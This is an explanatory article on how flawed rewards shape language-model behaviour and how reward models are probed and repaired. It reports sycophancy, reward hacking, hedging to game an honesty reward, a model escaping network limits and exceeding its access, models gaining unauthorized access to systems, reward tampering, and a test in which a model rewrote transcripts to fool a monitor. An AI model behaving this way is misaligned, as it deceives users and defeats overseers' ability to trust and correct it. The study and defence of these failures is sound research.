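OpenAI has described two cases in which rewards changed its chatbot's personality. It does not say in either case whether the faulty reward came from a learned reward model, a judge or something else.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on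 short-term feedback.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer leads by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 point. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by half a point, and training pushes the policy toward flattery. The order reverses once the ratings' weight passes 0.4, even though neither scorer has changed.

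This was probably not a dormant flaw in the strict sense, because agreeable answers are common. The bias in the ratings was harmless earlier because another reward outweighed it. But the practical result is similar, because each change could look good when tested alone, as OpenAI says it did, while the combination did harm.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test probably had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

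The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, and had recognized the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

The other case took much longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed several goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

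Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and one of them, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with others from the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked.

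OpenAI had applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. Some of these responses probably reinforced the habit, because the company reused model-written text to train later models. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

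This resembles Prime Intellect's experiment with secretly rewarded words, except that nobody had chosen the word. Creature metaphors fit easily into playful writing, so training could reinforce them while improving the style that OpenAI wanted. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool.

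A stray mention of a goblin is harmless, which partly explains why the investigation took months. A less visible habit could arise in the same way. OpenAI found this one because people could recognise and count a particular word.

### Loopholes in training environments

A reward can also fail because the environment lets the policy earn it without doing the task. *Kevin* (2025) describes a policy trained to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The policy had to replace existing code that used the PyTorch library with something faster. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy often copied the existing code or wrote a program that fell back on it.

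The researchers attribute this to tasks that were too hard for the policy. When every genuine attempt at a task fails, a copied program may be the only one in its group with a positive reward, and normalisation then gives it a large advantage. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which could solve more of the tasks.

The stronger model found a subtler shortcut. Some tasks asked it to combine several operations in one kernel, but it combined only the easy ones and left the slow operation, the one worth improving, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any response that still used PyTorch's functional operators. Whoever writes such a rule can state its effect exactly, which isn't possible with a retrained reward model, but the rule covers only the shortcut that someone has thought of.

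Anthropic had a related problem while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one.

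The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic doesn't say what kind of scorer gave that reward. A learned reward model or a judge could make this error by treating caveats as a sign of honesty, much as the reward model described earlier treated apologies as a sign of quality.

A rollback restores a saved copy of the policy from before it learned the unwanted behavior. The loophole remains, and the policy could learn to exploit it again with further training, perhaps at a different step. Anthropic therefore also changed the environments before continuing. It describes the notes and the caveats together and doesn't report how common either was before training began to reward it.

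### How Anthropic reviewed its environments

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit rewards until late in the model's training. The company then built automated tools to check environments and monitor training.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an automated process, run before Mythos Preview's training, that looked for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between a prompt's instructions and what its reward measured. The process led to many repairs, but Anthropic had not measured what share of the problems it found, and knew that some bad environments had got past it.

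According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), another Claude model summarised a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behavior during training and rated how surprising or concerning each one was. Researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. They found that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet and download data that would shorten its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes. In about 0.2%, it gained more access to the computer it was running on than the task allowed.

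Ordinary tests could easily miss behavior this rare, but a sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 30 successful escapes to the internet. A sample of that size would have only a 26% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million episodes. The internet exploit remained rare even in environments where it would have worked, and Anthropic doesn't explain why training didn't make it common.

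The company tested a key component of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. It flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. In some of the hacks it missed, the model did only the graded part of a task. In another, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it, which is a flaw in the grader rather than the environment.

Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts so that the monitor would be less likely to notice the hacks. A single rewrite lowered the detection rates but did not bring any of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this an unrealistically hard test because it does not train its models against the monitor. All of these figures are for known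 hacks, so they can't show how well the monitoring detects unfamiliar ones.

A different kind of problem came from a programming error that let the reward code see the policy's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning out of the reward because training on it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In some cases the reasoning also went to preference models, which are learned reward models. An error in the environment can therefore give such a model material that its developers did not intend it to score. This programming error also affected two earlier Claude models, and Anthropic does not know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

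By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a common specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Some of these had broken tasks or wrong settings rather than exploitable rewards, so the share with a reward flaw was smaller. The company doesn't report that share.

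In some cases, automated review correctly flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Reviewers who see many false alarms have reason to distrust the next warning, so a more sensitive monitor could make this problem worse unless its warnings are also more precise.

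Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the flawed environments to see how they could affect its behavior. Each had either been exploited in a real training run or been found exploitable during review. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The result shows what could happen if many flaws surfaced together, but not what a single rare flaw would do, because concentrating 80 known loopholes in one run makes exploitation much more frequent than in normal training.

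Anthropic suspects that flawed environments also contributed to real incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to computer systems during outside cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It later reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior and renewed its efforts to repair or remove bad environments. The link to reward hacking remains a hypothesis, and Anthropic also points to the design of the cybersecurity tests, in which the models were told they had no internet access.

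### The limits of developers' accounts

All of these cases come from people who noticed a problem and chose to publish it. The cases can't show how often training exposes a flaw, because nobody reports the runs in which a flaw surfaced but went unnoticed, or never surfaced. A company that monitors its training closely may also appear to have more problems than one that doesn't.

Disclosure can be late and incomplete. Anthropic published its account of the February rollback in August. The parts of its April system card and risk update on training monitoring don't mention the rollback. The company also removed some details about its environment checks from the public risk update to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update within a week of withdrawing it, but didn't give the reward weights.

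The accounts also rarely report how often an exploit appeared before training and what score it received then, and both numbers are needed to tell a dormant flaw from a visible bias. A developer with saved copies of the policy and the reward could measure both afterwards. The account of the collapsed run with the Qwen judge comes closest to reporting them. The researchers showed that the unchanged judge accepted empty answers, but they did not report how often the starting policy wrote them.

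Few developers say whether they could have found the flaw sooner. Anthropic clearly could have, because it dismissed warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that it should have paid more attention to its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Testing the Qwen judge ten times with the phrase "Thought process:" would almost certainly have exposed its flaw. The judge accepted the phrase at least 67% of the time on every set of questions, so the chance that it would reject it ten times in a row was below one in 50,000. But the researchers knew to try that phrase only because the policy had already found it. OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without goblins was just as simple, but nobody had a reason to make it before the goblins appeared.

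## Can an adversary find the flaws before training starts?

In most of the cases so far, people learned what to test for only after training exposed a flaw. An adversarial probe looks for flaws before the real training run. A program or another model searches for poor responses that the reward model scores highly, and developers use them to repair the reward model.

### Asking about behavior that hasn't happened

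Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) described an early version, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. In earlier methods, people judged clips of what an agent had already done, so the agent had to encounter an error before anyone could correct it. With ReQueST, people judge hypothetical behavior instead.

The method first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, using recorded behavior that was random in these experiments. An optimizer then uses this model to construct short sequences of behavior. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats. An agent acts on the learned reward only after the person is satisfied with it.

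The optimiser constructs four kinds of sequence:

- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal behavior that the reward model overrates
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe behavior
- sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. The reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward past the goal in the same direction. The first reward-maximising sequences led to the far corner, and labelling them corrected the error.

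The finished reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap, even when starting next to it. Two comparison methods, which collected labels only on real behaviour from the usual starting point, recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, leaving out the reward-maximising sequences did not hurt performance in this task, presumably because the other three kinds led to the same corrections. Also, the "person" was a program that knew the true reward.

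The optimizer can favor realistic sequences or informative ones. On the map, unrealistic jumps to distant positions were essential. In a car racing game, unrealistic sequences were hard to interpret, and realistic ones worked best. Invented examples helped only when the agent later met the situations they covered. When Reddy and colleagues tested the map agent from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than labels on real behavior, and sometimes did worse.

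*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later applied ReQueST in a 3D environment. Training produced about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behavior as standard reinforcement learning. The method still needs people who can recognize unsafe behavior.

### An adversary and a second reward model

Inventing behavior is easy with language models, since a response is only text, but asking a person about every invented response would be expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the person with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model likes and the second one dislikes. The adversary's reward is

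target score − λ × second score, if the target score is above T

target score − C, otherwise

T is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that a response scoring below the threshold T always earns less than one scoring above it. The researchers normalized both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

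The table shows what the formula rewards when λ is 10 and T is 0. The scores are invented.

| Response | Target score | Second score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response that both models rate highly | 1.5 | 1.5 | −13.5 |
| Bad response that only the target overrates | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 |
| Bad response that both models overrate | 3 | 3 | −27 |

Once a response passes the threshold, lowering the second score by one point is worth as much as raising the target score by ten. The adversary therefore looks for a response that the target scores slightly above average and the second model scores very low, rather than the response that the target scores highest.

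The heavy weight on the second score greatly increased the attack's success rate. In a test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the target scored the response above average while the gold score was among the lowest few percent. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts, compared with 16% with equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

After training the adversary, the researchers keep only those of its responses that pass the threshold and on which the two models' disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Without this filter, the success rate was 73%.

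Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversary's responses.

The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For each method, four people judged 50 pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored one response higher and the people preferred the other. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy on each reward model for three times as long as it took to reach the best results.

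| Target reward model | Success of Adv-RM | Success of the overtrained policy | What the target overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

The adversary had only 8 billion parameters but found errors in a reward model more than 40 times its size. An AI judge would have missed many of the errors it found. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, but Llama 405B, a much larger language model, confirmed only 24%.

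### Two rounds of repair

Adv-RM repairs a reward model by turning each successful attack into a new training comparison. The adversary's response becomes the rejected one, and an above-average response from the starting model becomes the preferred one. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. The attack no longer worked after two rounds of this process.

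Policies trained with the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. The best gold score in the synthetic experiment rose only slightly, so the repair mainly delayed the decline. The improvement was barely visible on RewardBench, a standard test, where the score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect the adversary's responses were too similar. A simpler method, which adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts, also did well, although training was less stable than with Adv-RM. So some of the benefit may come from showing the reward model any unfamiliar bad text, without a targeted search.

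Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and policy took 224 GPU hours. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672 hours, three times as much. If the policy run were much longer, the added hours would be a smaller share of the total, provided that the adversary didn't also need to train for longer.

Nobody labels the new pairs, so the repair relies on the second reward model being right. Human reviewers did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. If a developer retrained on such pairs, some would teach the target to reject responses no worse than the preferred ones.

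Errors that both reward models share are a more serious problem. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss them, but its formula also steers the adversary away from them. In the table of invented scores, the response with the shared flaw earns −27, less than the good response. If both reward models overrated a page of "Rayleigh", the adversary would learn not to write one.

The two reward models are likely to share errors when they have a lot in common. In the synthetic experiment, they learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. Reward models built on the same pretrained model can also inherit the same preferences from it. A second reward model trained by another developer on different data would share fewer errors, but both could still learn any bias common among annotators.

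### Three ways around the second reward model

Later designs replace the second reward model with other ways of recognising bad responses. They also differ in where they search and what they repair.

| Design | Search | Judge of quality | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Responses from an adversary trained against the target | A second reward model | The reward model |
| REFORM | Variants of responses in the training data, built one token at a time | A language model trained to write only good or only bad responses | The reward model |
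| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Responses from a "hacker" trained against the target | An "auditor" that reads the target's internal state | The reward during training, while the reward model stays the same |
| ARES | Harmful requests and answers to them | The model that writes the answers, plus a judge model | The reward model, then the policy |

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), needs no separately trained adversary. It first trains a language model on reversed preferences so that the model reliably writes bad responses. At each step, this model proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the response so far with each token added, and the program chooses a token that combines a high score with a reasonable probability. The result should be a bad response with a high score. To find good responses with low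 scores, the program starts from a model trained on the normal preferences and favors low-scoring tokens instead.

The method does this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fits best, since earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. For one data set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, this added about 4,300 comparisons to the existing 42,500. Accuracy on normal test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. The researchers then altered the test responses by padding them, capitalising or misspelling harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. In the version published in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report that REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average.

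REFORM's search works less well for the more dangerous kind of error, bad responses that the reward model overrates, which leads to reward hacking. The search clearly beat simpler methods at finding good responses that the model underrated, but it did only about as well as them at finding overrated bad ones. It found more of the overrated responses when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

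Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The hacker is a language model that is rewarded for getting high scores from the target reward model and for avoiding detection. The auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of a response, just before the reward model turns it into a score, and estimates the probability that the response deserves that score.

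The auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. The researchers therefore compute

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the hacker's response outscores the preferred response in the data, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the hacker's response matches the preferred one in the way it differs from the rejected one inside the reward model. In the sky example, the preferred answer scores 7, the rejected one 4 and the page of "Rayleigh" 10, so G is 1. If C is 0.2, the suspicion is 0.8. For a better explanation that also scored 10 but had a C of 0.9, the suspicion would be 0.1.

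During the real training run, the auditor's estimate, raised to a power of 2 or 3, multiplies the reward. In a test on 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all high-scoring, the auditor's probability averaged 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With a power of 2, a good response's score of 7 would be reduced to 5.5, and an exploit's score of 10 to 0.4. This works only for positive scores, because multiplying a score of −5 by the same small number would raise it to −0.2.

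The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three familiar problems, with one column each for flattery, length, and the number of programs that cheat on visible tests.

| Policy | Sycophantic answers | Average length in tokens | Programs that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
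| PPO with a reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor achieved this without making the policy less useful. With the auditor, 38.4% of programs passed hidden tests, compared with 37.1% under ordinary PPO. Retraining on the hacker's responses helped less than using the auditor, which suggests that the reward model's internal state contains information about exploits that is missing from its score.

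However, ordinary PPO found all three problems by itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about very rare flaws. The auditor also stays fixed during the real run and misses 5% to 9% of exploits. The missed exploits keep most of their reward, so training could gradually favor them. An auditor trained on flattery detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but neither was much better than chance at detecting cheating programs. The auditor might likewise miss other kinds of flaws it wasn't trained on.

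*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts as well as responses. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that looks legitimate, such as a forensics expert's request for a realistic deepfake to show a jury. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, and the target reward model scores both. The policy answers the same request, and a judge model rates how harmful the policy's answer is. The search then favors the kinds of request that have worked before.

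Testing the reward model and the policy together can reveal three kinds of failure. In Type A, the reward model scores a harmful answer highly, but the policy does not write one. In Type B, the policy writes a harmful answer, but the reward model gives it a low score. In Type C, the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly. Type A comes closest to a dormant flaw, while training can reinforce a Type C flaw right away.

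Liang and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. In nine hours on eight GPUs, the search produced 4,000 examples, and 63.5% of its attempts exposed a failure. Repairing the reward model and then the policy took four more hours, after which a second search succeeded in only 4.3% of attempts. The share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%, but on another test the policy refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%.

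The fall from 63.5% to 4.3% shows that the repair worked against this kind of search, but not whether flaws remain elsewhere, because both searches combined the same types of topic, persona, goal and tactic. The researchers say that ARES may miss rare cases and long conversations, and does not cover strings of odd characters designed to break a model's safeguards.

### Would training ever reach these flaws?

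An adversary could spend all its effort on flaws that normal training would never reach and miss the ones that training would find. According to the theory of rare errors, flaws that training never reaches may do no harm, so a high attack success rate does not by itself mean that a reward model is unsafe to train on.

In an extreme example, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*) trained a language model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on RewardBench 2. Before the reward model scored a response, a program replaced each token with another according to a fixed random table. This turned ordinary sentences into nonsense, so training could explore text that a language model would almost never write directly.

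The scrambled responses' average score rose from −18 at the start of training to 44 at the end, compared with 17 for answers from GPT-5. All 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Completely random tokens scored −3, so the reward model gives high scores to particular nonsense that takes a search to find, not to nonsense in general.

A normal policy would be very unlikely to reach such text. Suppose it would write each of 2,048 tokens with a probability of one in a million. By the end-point formula, with β at 0.1, the response would need a lead of about 2,800 points to take over, but its lead over GPT-5's answers is 26. Partial success may not help either. When the tokens were scrambled another way, responses cut off after 1,792 tokens scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30. Before that jump, the reward would have done little to push a policy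 further. The researchers also trained without a KL penalty, and adding one would have restrained the search.

Pathmanathan and Huang use this argument to defend their own repairs. They expected readers to ask whether a reward model that tolerates strange text would teach a policy to write it. They answer that training starts from a policy that doesn't write such text and that the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. The argument doesn't rule out every rare flaw, as the experiments with secretly rewarded words showed.

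The overtrained policies in the Adv-RM study allow a more direct comparison between the flaws an adversary finds and those training finds. In the synthetic experiment, training for three times the ideal length produced a successful attack on only about 8% of prompts, compared with more than 99% for Adv-RM. Even that 8% relies on the looser definition of success, which requires only that the target and the gold model disagree about which response is better. Most of the overtrained policy's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In the tests with human judges, overtrained policies succeeded more often, on 18% to 24% of prompts, but still far less often than Adv-RM.

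These figures support the objection, but the runs were short. The synthetic run had 150 steps and the others 240, with a batch size of 64 and four responses per prompt. Even if every batch contained 64 prompts, 240 steps would produce only about 61,000 rollouts. A flaw that affects one response in a million would have a 6% chance of appearing in that many. The results show that training seldom reaches such flaws in short runs, but a run with millions of rollouts could reach them more often.

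The comparison also shows which flaws the adversary misses. Excessive formatting is a mild fault that the second reward model might not punish much, so Adv-RM is unlikely to find it, although training did. Flattery is a more important example. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on flattery and cheating to biases that both of its reward models had learned from the same data. Ordinary training found those biases easily.

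Bukharin and colleagues also found that attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other reward models, and that attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. But Adv-RM selects attacks that a second reward model scores low, and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was the second model in the attacks on the other two. The search therefore favored attacks that would not transfer to it, which makes the low transfer weak evidence that each reward model has its own flaws and that a second one is a good check. A developer still can't assume that attacks found on one reward model will expose the flaws of the next, and has to repeat the search after every retraining.

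Repairs also transfer unevenly between kinds of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models to resist several kinds of altered text at once, including typing errors, swapped tokens and inserted sentences. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good response in 2.3% of tests before this training and in 0.03% after it. But when a language model replaced words in a bad response to try to make it outscore a good one, the attack still worked 97% of the time, compared with 99% before, though it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Defenses against swapped words often did little against inserted sentences.

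The same study also contains the best evidence that repairing errors on misspelled or scrambled text can help training, even though policies rarely write such text. Policies trained with the hardened reward models moved less far from their starting point than policies trained with the original reward model. At the stronger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred responses from the first group in 46% of comparisons and from the second in 40%. At the weaker penalty, the split was 46% to 43%.

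The most strongly hardened reward model fitted normal held-out comparisons worse than the original, but the policy trained against it still won, so better accuracy on normal responses can't explain the gain. More likely, learning to reject unreachable bad text also corrected some errors that training would have reached. Adv-RM's delayed decline also suggests this. An adversary's examples can be useful training data even if no policy would have written them, though the gains Tamber and colleagues measured were small.

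To decide whether training can reach a particular flaw, a developer has to look at the policy as well as the reward model. The useful measure is how often the policy produces any response with the same fault. The probability of the exact response that an adversary found is easy to calculate but misleading, because any long response is extremely improbable. If the starting policy leaves out punctuation in one response in 10,000, a run of 100,000 rollouts will contain about ten such responses even before training makes them more common.

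It also matters how far a flawed response outscores the alternatives. Adv-RM counts an attack as successful even if the target reward model scores the response just above average, but training would barely reinforce that response if better answers in the same group scored much higher. Training could also reach a flawed response through similar, more common ones. For example, chatbots often restate part of a question, which could lead a policy step by step to repeating the whole prompt. Gibberish in the middle of a long text has no such obvious starting point. Bukharin and colleagues did not measure how often normal policies repeat the whole prompt or produce such gibberish.

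ARES does a rough version of this check when it separates Type A failures from Type C. But a policy that gives a safe answer once may give a harmful one later. Even after 1,000 safe answers to the same request, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 similar rollouts would contain about 300 harmful answers.

An adversary trained much like the real policy is more likely to find flaws that the real policy could reach. The hacker in Adversarial Reward Auditing starts from the same model as the real policy and is trained with a KL penalty for moving away from it, so its training resembles the real run. Like the overtrained policies, however, it will probably miss the rarest flaws if its training is much shorter than the real run.

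## Can fixed probes find them without training an adversary?

Training an adversary takes a lot of computing time. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computing time of the small training run described earlier. A fixed probe needs less because it takes its test responses from a rule or an existing model, rather than using the reward model's scores to train an adversary. But it can only find flaws that show up in those responses.

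### Changing a response without changing its quality

Two responses that mean the same thing should get about the same score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by altering comparisons from the original RewardBench in 28 ways. Some alterations are mechanical, such as extra spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety.

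Most alterations affect both responses in a pair, so the ranking should stay the same even if the text gets slightly worse. The researchers report the net fall in ranking accuracy. For example, if an alteration reverses 20 correct rankings out of 100 and corrects five wrong ones, accuracy falls by only 15 points although 25 rankings have changed.

The table shows results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of ten high-ranking reward models in the study.

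| Alteration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Right and wrong math solutions swap answer formats | 95% | 73% |
| The comment "bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "Bad" after every line of the right program, "good" after every line of the wrong one | 93% | 22% |

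The comment "bad" does not lower accuracy when both programs contain it. The fall to 22%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, must therefore come from the contrast between the comments, which the reward model treats as evidence of quality. This could well be a dormant flaw. Programmers seldom write "good" after every line, so a policy would probably do so very rarely at first, but training could reinforce the behavior once it appeared.

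Some alterations change the prompt instead of the responses, for example by encoding it in a simple cipher. If the reward model fails on these, the reason may only be that it could not decode the prompt.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to 10 times the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On the harder chat comparisons, this cut the average fall in accuracy caused by the alterations from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and it helped with alterations not used in training. Accuracy on the unaltered comparisons dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%, but an AI judge still preferred the responses obtained with the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same alterations to compare other ways of training robust reward models.

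A reward model can pass this test and still have serious flaws. If it ranks flattery above a frank answer both before and after a paraphrase, its accuracy does not change. The altered responses also stay close to the originals. Paraphrasing an explanation of Rayleigh scattering or adding typos to it does not produce a page of one repeated word, so the test does not measure how the model would score such a page.

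### Editing one feature at a time

A list of alterations covers only the features that someone thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose the features. This makes the method more than a fixed probe, but the language model is not an adversary, because it learns to explain the reward model's scores rather than to raise them.

The explainer reads a prompt and two responses and proposes features that might account for the higher score. For each proposal, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A proposal passes if the edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. The explainer then trains on both the passing and failing proposals.

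One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed feature was giving a direct answer before any background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. A rewrite can raise a score just by making the text smoother, but if that were the whole effect, the second score would have risen too.

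The best explainer's proposals passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, 25% would pass. So even a trained explainer is wrong about half the time, and a developer has to run the edits to know which explanations to trust.

The researchers identified six suspected biases in one reward model from 50 pairs of responses. The model seemed to overrate padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's own details, extra topics, assertive language and precise statements of uncertainty. They then added such features to the rejected responses in ordinary comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a test of known reward hacks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the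 biases.

The explainer can propose only features that distinguish the two responses it reads, so it would not propose a page of "Rayleigh" if neither response contains one. Its proposals could still lead a developer to the flaw. If an extra mention of "Rayleigh" raises the score, the developer can add ten more, then a hundred, and check whether the score keeps rising. This extension would suit flaws that training reaches through similar, more common responses. Such flaws can spread quickly. It would not find a flaw if all similar responses have correct scores.

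### Scoring every possible one-token response

If responses are short enough, a program can score every possible one, so nobody has to choose examples. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search that scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete response to a question, such as the one about the greatest thing ever. The vocabulary, which includes words, parts of words, fragments of code and emoji, has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Christian and colleagues later used the same search, with 54 prompts, to study the inherited preferences described earlier.

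For one prompt and one token, this search is complete because the program scores every token, however rarely a policy would write it. Any badly overrated token must be near the top of the sorted list, so a person can look for it there without reading all 128,000 entries.

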